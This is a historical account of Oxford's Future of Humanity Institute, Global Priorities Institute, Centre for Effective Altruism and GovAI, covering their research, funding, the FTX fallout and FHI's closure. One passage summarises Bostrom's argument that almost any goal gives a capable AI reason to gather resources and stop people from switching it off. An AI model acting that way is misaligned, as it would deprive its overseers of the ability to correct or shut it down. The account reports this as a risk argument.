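# Oxford's longtermist and AI-risk organisations, 2016 to 2022

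## The Oxford organisations and how they grew

Between 2016 and 2022, Oxford was one of the world's main centres for research on existential risk, AI governance and longtermist philosophy. Most of the people involved worked for one of four linked organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were research institutes in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was a charity outside the university. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) started as a team within FHI and has been an independent nonprofit since 2021.

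Effective altruism, the movement CEA exists to build, uses evidence and argument to find the ways of helping that do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count, even if nobody died as it took power. AI governance is the study of the rules, institutions and politics that shape how people build and use AI.

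| Organisation | Opened | Key people at the start | Legal home | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005 | Nick Bostrom, founder | Oxford University, until FHI closed in April 2024 | Humanity's long-run prospects, existential risk, AI |
| CEA | 2012 | William MacAskill and Toby Ord, among others | Charity | Building the effective altruism community |
| GovAI | 2017 | Allan Dafoe, founder | FHI until 2021, then an independent nonprofit | Policy and politics of AI |
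| GPI | 2018 | Hilary Greaves, director | Oxford University, until GPI closed in July 2025 | Philosophy and economics of doing the most good |

FHI was the first of these organisations by some years. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had also studied physics and computational neuroscience, was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when he heard that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, planned to fund research on the future at the university. According to the journalist Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Martin made what was then the largest gift in the university's history in 2005, and a small part of it gave Bostrom three years of funding, enough for a few salaries. His early hires included Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who stayed until the institute closed and wrote its final report, and Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher.

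Effective altruism developed nearby, with some of the same people. In 2009 Ord met MacAskill, then a graduate student, and they talked for five hours in a graveyard about the duty to give. Together they started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective. CEA followed as an umbrella organisation for that group and for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. (The legal charity behind CEA took the name Effective Ventures in 2022, and CEA carried on as a project within it.) The movement's first concern was poverty in poor countries. Over the following decade many of its leading members, including Ord, came to think that reducing existential risk mattered more, which brought their views close to what Bostrom had been writing since 2001.

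The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was the most conventionally academic of the four. By its own account, it set out to answer unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, and to get other academics working on them. The contents page of the essay collection introduced by Cargill and John's *Matter that Matters* lists Greaves, a professor of philosophy, as GPI's director and MacAskill as a senior research fellow. Its staff published in philosophy and economics journals, ran workshops and trained young economists for doctoral programmes.

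### Growth after *Superintelligence*

FHI was small for its first decade. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that the constant search for grants pulled them into work at the edge of their interests. They still published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this output may have been meant to satisfy funders. Much of the work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory.

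The change came through a book that Bostrom began in 2009. It was about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until it displaced the rest, and the book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. Much of its argument rests on two claims that Bostrom had set out in a 2012 paper. The first is that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, because a very capable system could have almost any goal. The second is that almost any goal gives such a system reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Together, the claims imply that such a system is likely to be dangerous unless its designers take care to prevent it.

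The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up incubator Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Musk soon became a donor to FHI. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that his was the first major donation anywhere for work on AI safety. Sandberg also dates the substantial rise in FHI's income from the book's success. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, later became the institute's most important funder.

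The book probably deserves a little less credit than this suggests. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, with Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind among the speakers. It hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, so it already had a team to fund when the money came.

Two AI centres started in 2016: the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a joint venture with Cambridge and other universities. The next year Dafoe joined to set up the Governance of AI Program, which became GovAI. The reasoning was that even if somebody solved the technical problem of making AI safe, companies and governments might not use the solution. The program grew into FHI's largest team.

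In 2018 GPI opened and FHI began two schemes to train its own recruits. Sandberg writes that job applicants had often seemed too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in other people's. So the Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to learn and to find their own questions. The other scheme funded doctoral students already at Oxford whose work was related to FHI's. They came from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology.

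Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg kept a floor plan from October 2019, when FHI was at what he calls the point of maximal density, with desks in every space that could fit one. FHI's size peaked then because the faculty began to limit its hiring and fundraising in 2020.

### How FHI worked

Bostrom wanted to spare his researchers most of an academic's usual duties. They did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in journals eased as the funding came with fewer conditions. They held very few planning meetings and met mainly to argue about ideas, often in front of the whiteboards around the central room. Bostrom protected his own time at least as carefully. Tanya Singh, who ran operations and was at times his assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on his door seven or eight times in five years.

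The drawback was that jobs at FHI were insecure. FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years because, as Sandberg explains, the university made it almost impossible to fire anyone, and a short contract let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. He guesses from memory that about 30% of those hired were offered an extension. If that is even roughly right, most could expect to leave within three years. Sandberg thinks this selected for researchers who loved the work over those who wanted a career. The turnover also meant that FHI had to recruit constantly to stay the same size, so a limit on hiring would hurt it sooner than it would hurt a department of tenured professors.

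FHI's research topics were temporary too. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. It would find a neglected question, show that progress on it was possible, attract good people to it and then let it go. FHI largely wound down its enhancement work once the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. A project on which jobs computers could take over, which produced the much-quoted 47% figure, moved to other programmes at Oxford. So did a study, funded by a reinsurance company, of what happens when a whole industry relies on the same catastrophe models. GovAI was the largest project to start at FHI and then leave.

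This informal structure suited a dozen people better than forty. Sandberg says that such a structure cannot survive beyond a certain size and that FHI needed to replace it gradually with something firmer, but admits that "we somewhat failed" to do so.

### The argument for strong longtermism

These institutes' work ranged from moral philosophy to tests of software. The most ambitious piece of philosophy was a GPI working paper, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which defends a stronger view than longtermism as defined above. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, meaning everything from about a century onwards. More exactly, they claim that in the most important decisions, such as how a society should spend its money, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for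 the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

Greaves and MacAskill use malaria bednets as their point of comparison, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat that as roughly the most good that money can do in the near term.

They then put the expected number of future beings at 10^24 or more. An expected number is an average weighted by probability, so a small chance of an enormous population can account for most of it. For instance, if people settled the Milky Way, there might be 10^36 lives, and even a 0.01% chance of that adds 10^32 to the average.

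The size of the future proves nothing by itself if the effects of our actions fade with time, as most presumably do. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, and survival is a less certain one. Anything that changes the odds between two such conditions has effects that do not fade.

Their pandemic example puts the pieces together. They take the risk that a pandemic wipes out humanity within a century to be about 1 in 22,000, and assume that $250 billion spent on health systems would cut that risk by a hundredth. There are 2.5 billion lots of $100 in $250 billion, so the gain from each $100 is:

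(1/22,000) × (1/100) × 10^24 ÷ 2.5 billion ≈ 200 million lives

This is far more than the 0.025 lives that $100 saves through bednets, but nearly all of the difference comes from the estimate of 10^24 future lives. Greaves and MacAskill also give a figure of 10^14 for readers who give no credence to space settlement or conscious computers. On that figure, the same spending saves only 0.02 lives per $100, slightly fewer than bednets, and their asteroid example falls much further short. Only AI still does better than bednets, at 100 lives per $100. That result rests on their own estimates that there is at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates, so a reader who uses the lower figure has to trust their judgement about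 AI to accept the conclusion.

Other objections are more philosophical. One is that we should make people's lives good but have no reason to create more people, which would remove much of what makes extinction especially bad. Thornley, in his *Summary* of the paper for GPI, gives the reply that shaping advanced AI could also prevent a future full of bad lives, and that this matters on any plausible view. Another objection is that we are clueless about what our actions will do in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill consider five versions of this objection and find none of them fatal.

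They worry more about what philosophers call fanaticism, the willingness to give up a near-certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one. Spending $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, when the same money would certainly help many people now, looks fanatical. They reply that always refusing such trades also has strange consequences, and that the probabilities here may not be small enough to raise the problem. They hold this conclusion tentatively. Within GPI, Thorstad (2021) also questioned the view, suggesting in *The scope of longtermism* that it may hold for a narrower class of decisions than many longtermists suppose.

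### Ord's estimates of the risk

Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% for AI as a deliberately low figure. In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI whose goals conflict with ours at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, a hundred times higher than their figure. This is the largest single risk on his list, and he puts the total chance of existential catastrophe in that period at 1 in 6. He gives the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres wide hits the Earth in the same period as 1 in 150 million.

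The two ends of that range rest on very different evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, and our species has survived natural hazards of all kinds for more than 200,000 years. In 2019 Ord and two colleagues used that survival record to show that the yearly risk from nature must be low. There is no such record for AI, so Ord's 1 in 10 is a considered judgement, and he warns that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer for the risk from human-level machine intelligence was 5%, so Ord's judgement was not eccentric. But FHI staff helped to run that survey, and the respondents had no record to go on either.

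Toby Ord's *The Precipice* reached a wider audience than anything else FHI produced after *Superintelligence*. It warned at length about pandemics and appeared as the first Covid lockdowns began. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly in 2021.

### TruthfulQA

FHI also did experiments. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat false things that people commonly say. Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans were at Oxford, and Jacob Hilton was at OpenAI. They distinguished two reasons a model can be wrong. It may have learned too little, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got a multiplication wrong. Or it may have learned its training text so well that it repeats false answers people often write. They called these false answers imitative falsehoods and predicted that larger models would produce more of them.

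TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380, which they did not test. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could get full marks for truthfulness by always saying "No comment". The researchers therefore also graded whether each answer was informative.

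The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for the human baseline. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% against 87%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. For example, when Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while a mid-sized version answered that the mirror would shatter.

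The questions were partly chosen to defeat the largest GPT-3, which may have produced this pattern. Lin and colleagues had two good answers to that objection. The same pattern appeared in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a family of models that had played no part in the selection. Larger models also did better when one to three words in each question were changed to turn it into ordinary trivia, so awkward phrasing was not the main problem. The human score is weaker evidence because it comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Lin and colleagues concluded that making models bigger would help less than training them on some goal other than imitating web text.

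Those scores are for models that are now long out of date. Ough reports that major developers still use the test, but its standing has slipped. The original multiple-choice version let a model find the right option by spotting the odd one out, and in 2025 the authors replaced it with a version that offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that this version also gives away answers. True and false answers differ in length, in hedging and in how often they open with a negation, so a program can do well without any factual knowledge. The paper also offers a cleaned set of 476 questions on which those clues barely help. None of this overturns the 2021 result, which rested mainly on full written answers that the authors graded by hand, but a high multiple-choice score today is weaker evidence of a model's truthfulness than it appears to be.

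People who worked in and around these organisations still disagree about a few people's control of the funding, the freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising, and why GovAI left the university.

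## Money, a shared office and the dispute over concentration

FHI had very little money in its first decade. Sandberg reports that about 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's gift had created. The reinsurer Amlin, which paid for the study of shared catastrophe models, gave 20%, and private donors gave the rest. The sums he lists add up to roughly £4.2 million.

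According to a comment from those years that Sandberg quotes, FHI's constant search for grants also required less relevant work, which could put off the private donors whose money might have made the search unnecessary. Two larger grants followed the success of *Superintelligence*. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Elon Musk had given $10 million, and the European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on decisions under extreme uncertainty.

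Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, then funded FHI on a larger scale. It gave FHI £1.62 million at a time when FHI was spending about £1 million a year (Open Philanthropy, 2017). FHI planned to put £1 million of the grant into its reserves so that it could offer someone a job before hearing whether a grant application had succeeded, or keep a researcher on between grants.

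### The 2018 award

The next award was eight times larger. It was worth up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The £6 million paid up front was more than the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in the first decade.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists a maximum grant of £13.4 million over three years, with part of it "conditional on successful hiring". The largest portions were for staff in the Research Scholars Programme, biosecurity research and the Governance of AI Program. The 2020 hiring freeze therefore prevented FHI from spending the salary money it already had on new staff and from making the hires that would have released more.

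By January 2021, when Open Philanthropy last updated its figures, it had committed $12.3 million. That was £9 million to £10 million at the exchange rates of those years, so more than £3 million had not yet been committed. Sandberg writes that a large part of the award was never spent. He blames both the freeze and the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments.

Open Philanthropy still kept giving. It had earlier given £1.3 million to support research scholars, and in 2021 it gave another $3.1 million for early-career researchers. The eight FHI grants it lists total $20.4 million.

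GPI received smaller sums, often over longer periods. Open Philanthropy first gave it £2.4 million over five years in February 2018, partly to hire three research fellows. It added $3.3 million in 2020, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, records another $3.3 million over four years from 2021. A further $2.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 brought the total to about $12 million. Sandberg concludes from FHI's history that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a lot of money. FHI's 2018 award supports this, since it was more than FHI could use.

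### How far Effective Ventures grew

Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, also grew quickly, but much less than its headline income did. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* lists its income as £15.5 million for the year to June 2020, £18.6 million for 2021 and £140.6 million for 2022.

Most of that last jump comes from a change in what the figures cover. The British charity took control of its American sister charity on 1 July 2021, so the 2022 figure covers both, while the earlier ones cover only the British charity. The 2022 figure also counts the £27.8 million that the American charity already held at the takeover as a donation. The separate figures are in Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022*.

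| Year to June | Income reported to the Charity Commission | British charity alone | Both charities, like for like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £15.5m | £15.5m | – |
| 2021 | £18.6m | £18.6m | £39.9m |
| 2022 | £140.6m | £55.7m | £112.8m |

The last column leaves out the £27.8 million and any gains or losses on investments. On either fair comparison, income roughly tripled in a year. The British charity's income included £17 million for a single building, without which it would have about doubled. Some of the rest came with projects that had just joined. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, brought in £12.5 million across the two charities, and GovAI brought in £5.6 million.

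The two charities passed on much of this money as grants. They spent £79.2 million that year, including £50.3 million in grants, of which £3.8 million went to the Against Malaria Foundation. Effective Ventures' income is therefore a poor guide to research spending in Oxford.

### Trajan House and the plans for more space

In 2021 FHI moved from crowded rooms in the city centre to Trajan House, a former school. GPI, CEA and the Forethought Foundation, a research charity that MacAskill worked with, moved in too, and GovAI and the data publisher Our World in Data had desks there. Open Philanthropy gave the university and CEA $776,271 in two grants for the new office.

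Sandberg writes that a key idea behind the building was that people from different organisations, and their visitors, would mix naturally and talk. They were meant to do this in the large lunch room, where somebody working on the ethics of future generations could eat with the people who ran the movement's conferences or advised graduates on their careers. However, FHI's staff missed the huge whiteboards of their old office.

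In the building they shared with charities, FHI's staff were still bound by university rules, which barred them from using the nap room. The move cost FHI and GPI more than they had expected. By June 2022 the funds that Effective Ventures Foundation held for them were overdrawn by £650,000 and £964,000 respectively, partly because their shares of the rent and running costs had continued to mount. Both institutes found money to cover the deficits the following year.

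On 1 April 2022 Effective Ventures also completed the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside Oxford, for £15.0 million. The money came from a £17 million donation that the donor had reserved for the project. The charity wanted a place for conferences and for researchers to work together on global problems, and seven groups had used the house on a trial basis by the end of June. The charity also spent £1.5 million improving Lakeside, a property that provided accommodation in Oxford.

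According to its *Operations Team* job advert, the Centre for Effective Altruism also planned a second office, in the city centre, for 150 to 200 people, because Trajan House could not meet the demand. It sought a project manager who would be comfortable with decisions "in the range of millions of pounds". Staff benefits included free vegan food, a gym and £5,000 a year for mental health.

Trajan House is still in use in 2026, but FHI and GPI have closed and GovAI has left. CEA has run the building since August 2025, and it is now the main base for CEA and Forethought. People from 80,000 Hours, Longview and the Future of Life Institute also work there, as do some staff of Coefficient Giving, which has funded organisations in the building.

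### The summer of 2022

Much of the confidence behind these plans came from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had become a billionaire through his crypto exchange, FTX. His FTX Foundation ran the Future Fund, which made grants to longtermist projects. Ough writes that for one summer every other person at Trajan House seemed to be travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his giving. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Ord was apparently one of the few to show some reluctance.

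FTX collapsed in November 2022, though Ough dates the collapse to October. Millions of people had lost money to fraud, and the scandal damaged the reputation of everyone who had been close to Bankman-Fried.

Effective Ventures Foundation, the British charity, recorded £1.48 million in donations from the FTX Foundation in the year to June 2022, less than 3% of its income. The bigger loss was the money that projects had expected to receive, and they had to find other donors or cut their plans. FTX's creditors might also demand past donations back from the two Effective Ventures charities. In December 2022 the Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into the British charity.

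GPI kept its main funder, at least. Open Philanthropy gave it two more grants in 2023, worth $5.6 million together.

### The dispute over concentration

Supporters of this arrangement argue that close contact and flexible funding let neglected subjects grow. Sandberg points out that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear goal and a place in a single discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Biosecurity is an example of what a more adventurous donor could do. In 2016 Open Philanthropy paid about $116,000 for FHI to hire one specialist, Piers Millett. By early 2020 FHI had a biosafety team, which noticed the coronavirus outbreak and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up a forecasting project that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day.

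This is a strong argument for flexible funding but a weaker one for relying on so few donors, because several independent donors could have taken the same risks.

The best-known criticism came from inside FHI. Carla Zoe Cremer was at FHI and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they wrote their paper. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field's founding ideas form what they call a techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs:

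- Transhumanism, in their sense, holds that there is value in humans becoming, or giving rise to, beings with longer and richer lives.
- Total utilitarianism holds that we should make the total amount of wellbeing as large as possible, partly by creating more happy people.
- Strong longtermism is the view that Greaves and MacAskill defend.

Cremer and Kemp object that these beliefs are built into the definition of existential risk. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. On that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They think most people would reject this view, and that a field which studies threats to everybody should not depend on it.

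Their evidence about what people believe is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of respondents were men. Neither survey shows what the public wants from the far future, a question they say needs much more research. They accept that an unpopular view can still be true, but argue that relying on one view is risky when we are this uncertain about morality. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of what makes extinction bad, and they want the public to have a say in what the field recommends.

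Funding matters to Cremer and Kemp's argument because the main donors seem to share the approach. They say the writing of Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, strongly echoes it. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI and $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021.

### How people received the paper

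Cremer described what happened before publication in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. She wrote that the published paper was version 28 and that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. By her account, some senior scholars told the authors privately that criticising central figures would cost them funding from effective altruist sources. Some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending donors. Others thanked the authors but did not want their names connected with the arguments.

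Several funders replied in public. MacAskill apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to help fund detailed criticism of longtermism. A grantmaker called Nick wrote that the paper would not count against the authors or their institutions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the authors about funders did not speak for the organisation. The head of EA Funds, one of Effective Ventures' projects, also offered to pay for critiques.

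These replies are good evidence that the funders did not intend to punish anybody. They do less to answer Cremer's complaint, which was mostly about researchers acting on their own guesses of how funders would react. She admits she does not know whether their fears were justified. But when there are only a few donors, even a mistaken fear can keep researchers quiet, because anyone who offends one donor has few others to turn to.

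Some of the resistance may have been to the quality of *Democratising Risk*. One commenter thought the paper tried to cover too much and often asserted a problem, with a citation or two, where it needed an argument. The commenter also complained that it ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a voice in a democracy. The commenter thought it reasonable for someone to lose funding over bad criticism, but conceded that people inside a school of thought find it hard to tell bad criticism from unwelcome criticism. Cremer and Kemp (2024) later published the paper as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

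### Nick Beckstead's roles

Beckstead's career is a useful test of both positions because the dates and sums are on record. He was a research fellow at FHI before joining Open Philanthropy in 2014, where he investigated the 2017 and 2018 awards to FHI, together worth up to £15 million, and GPI's first grant of £2.4 million. He became a trustee of Effective Ventures in July 2021. According to his EA Forum profile, he became chief executive of the FTX Foundation that November and ran the Future Fund until he and his team resigned a year later.

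His knowledge of FHI made him a better judge in some ways. The published case for the 2017 grant includes criticisms that an outsider might have missed. Junior researchers had little supervision, and Bostrom, whose own work already had funding, gave them limited guidance. Open Philanthropy therefore warned that extra money might produce much less than a proportional gain.

The far larger award came the next year, but much of the money was for programmes led by people other than Bostrom, so that warning was not simply ignored. Open Philanthropy also had a committee decide on several later grants, including those for GPI in 2020 and for the shared office, which reduced its reliance on one person's opinion.

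The critics have a stronger case about independence. FTX gave Oxford's longtermists a second very rich donor, which should have made them less dependent on the first. But the person in charge of the new fund had already evaluated FHI and GPI for Open Philanthropy, so a group he had found unconvincing there could not count on a fresh opinion.

The board of Effective Ventures was similarly close-knit. Of its six trustees in the year to June 2022, Beckstead, Ord and Cotton-Barratt had worked at FHI, and MacAskill was at GPI. None of this shows that Beckstead or anyone else punished a critic or favoured a friend. Effective Ventures also disclosed in its accounts that one of its trustees ran the FTX Foundation while the foundation was donating to it. After FTX failed, however, Beckstead was on the board of a charity that might have to return money from the foundation he had just left.

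## Why FHI and its faculty fell out

FHI was already shrinking in the summer of 2022. Two years earlier it had lost the freedom to hire and to raise money. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and writes that the university imposed it. In the statement it posted when it closed, FHI gave only the year and said the faculty had imposed the freeze. The two sides sometimes negotiated exceptions to the hiring freeze. There were probably exceptions on fundraising too, since Open Philanthropy gave FHI $3.1 million in 2021.

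Because its contracts were short, FHI kept losing staff, and it could now rarely replace them. It could not take on new research scholars, and GovAI left the university in 2021. Sandberg notes that in 2022 FHI lost the ability to update its own website. When Tanya Singh, who ran operations, left that June, FHI had only as many staff as when she arrived in 2017. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Hammond told Ough that it felt as if FHI "was dying a slow death".

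In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a racist email he had written in 1996, and he published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him and investigated until August, when it told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues, and staff told Ough that the university refused to discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for the director.

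In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Hammond heard the news the following March from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

The freeze began in 2020, so three later events cannot have caused it: Cotton-Barratt's critical resignation letter in August 2021, the collapse of FTX in November 2022, and the row over the email, which broke out two months after that. All three may have made it harder for FHI to recover.

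Almost everything else known about the dispute comes from FHI's side. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment when Ough approached him. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with the same short statement it had issued when FHI closed, and the faculty has not published its reasons for the freeze. Asterisk, the magazine that published Ough's article, disclosed in the piece that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder. That is a reason for some caution, although Ough's sources include several of FHI's harshest critics.

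### Complaints about the faculty

The best-known complaint concerns a small grant. Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had started at FHI as a volunteer doing the most junior office work, had to read and write 308 emails before FHI could spend the money, even though the donor had approved the grant and the university had accepted it. FHI's administrators joked that this amount of work was a unit, "the Oxford". Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it" in the EA Forum discussion of Sandberg's report, where he also confirmed the number of emails.

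Sandberg tells this story as part of FHI's final years, but Flynn was at FHI by 2017, so it may well have happened before the freeze. Bostrom was certainly complaining by 2018, when he wrote a poem about FHI at Oxford that mentions "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules". He seems to have thought the bureaucracy worth tolerating, because the same poem praises the hiding places that such an inefficient university leaves for unusual projects. But he later told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and limits seemed meant "to throw sand into the gears". Several former staff said that relations had worsened after Timpson became chair.

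A more serious case came during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's Covid-19 forecasting project in the first wave, wanted to extend it to medium-range global forecasts, which could have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit needed to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

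Ough (2025) reports, in a chapter of his book called *The Misfit Prodigy*, the view among FHI staff that this kind of delay led to deaths. Nobody can know that, because it depends on how accurate the forecasts would have been and whether any government would have acted on them. Kulveit more mildly blamed "some mismatch between the timescale of the crisis" and the time universities take to process grants. He was still preparing for a second wave, so the problem probably arose before late 2020. If so, ordinary procedure stopped the project rather than the freeze.

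Sandberg also complains that senior hires from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". He adds that the insistence on conventional academic careers stopped FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI lost one recruit because the faculty moved too slowly. But FHI's own policy of offering short contracts must have made senior hiring harder too. The philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out in the same EA Forum discussion that mid-career academics, especially those with families, will not leave a permanent post for a short contract.

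Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the university intended the freeze and related measures to throttle FHI's work. The emails, the lost grant and the slow appointments are weak evidence of that, because a cumbersome bureaucracy produces such things without ill will. The freeze is better evidence, because somebody had to decide on it. The news shocked Chappell, who thought it extremely unusual for a philosophy department to stop an institute raising money. But a faculty might do this because it wants an institute to fail, or because it has lost confidence in the people running it.

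### Complaints about Bostrom's management

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spent four years at FHI dealing with the faculty, then left to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He thought the biggest cause of FHI's end was probably "garden variety incompetence on Bostrom's part" in managing the relationship. He wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and that he had partly repaired its relations with the faculty and the Oxford Martin School, at least for a while. He left years before the freeze and did not see the final quarrel, but if relations already needed repair when he was there, Timpson's arrival in 2018 cannot be the whole explanation.

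Many of FHI's offences were small. The university told staff off for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges. None of this would justify a freeze, but somebody in the faculty had to deal with each case, and Bostrom spent little time on maintaining good relations with the faculty.

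Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, made a similar criticism in his resignation letter. He addressed it to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom was bad at delegating and reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also thought Bostrom had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university.

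The letter later reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year". Only the faculty could confirm the delay. The letter came after the freeze but is still useful evidence about it, because Cotton-Barratt was describing how Bostrom had run FHI for years. He was not hostile to Bostrom. In 2024 he told Ough that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI" and that he had written the letter hoping to improve the institute.

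Sandberg mostly blames the faculty, describing FHI's last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", so his account of FHI's own failings may be the most persuasive. He admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and writes that it several times made serious mistakes in its communications with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them. He gives no examples. Cremer, the former research scholar who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, told Ough more bluntly that stubbornness may be a virtue in a philosopher but is a poor quality in the head of an institute that has to survive in a political environment.

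FHI's staff also had some warning. In 2019 they held a brainstorming session on what might destroy the institute and voted on each other's suggestions in a shared document. Many named administrative obstacles, and some specifically named a hiring freeze. One popular suggestion was that too much of FHI's research would end up in private Google documents and never have a wider effect. The former colleague who told Ough about the list thought the same had happened to the list.

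### Different ideas of good work

Better management might not have prevented the falling-out, because FHI and the faculty disagreed about what good work was. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals", while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom saw the same difference in hiring. He said that when a teacher of ancient philosophy retired after 40 years, the faculty would hire another, whereas FHI wanted to be free to change its subjects.

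The gap widened as FHI grew. FHI had less need to please academic journals and came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. An academic in another department told Ough they had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for" FHI.

After the closure, people on the EA Forum argued about whether the faculty should have valued FHI's fame. Some thought FHI's work would be remembered longer than most academic philosophy. Others replied that influence is different from prestige, and that FHI had few well-known papers for an institute that had lasted nearly two decades. Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige when it was young and would eventually give Oxford more prestige than it had received.

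In another discussion there, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a commenter sympathised with the university because FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, citing a proposal for a national institute for biological security. Somebody else pointed out that this was a weak example, because social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial.

GPI shared FHI's faculty, main funder and building, and studied many of the same questions, including human extinction and the risks from AI, yet it kept receiving large grants while FHI was under the freeze. This counts against the idea that the faculty was hostile to the subject. It also counts against a former CEA employee's suspicion, shared with Ough, that the university had a grudge against effective altruism, since MacAskill worked at GPI.

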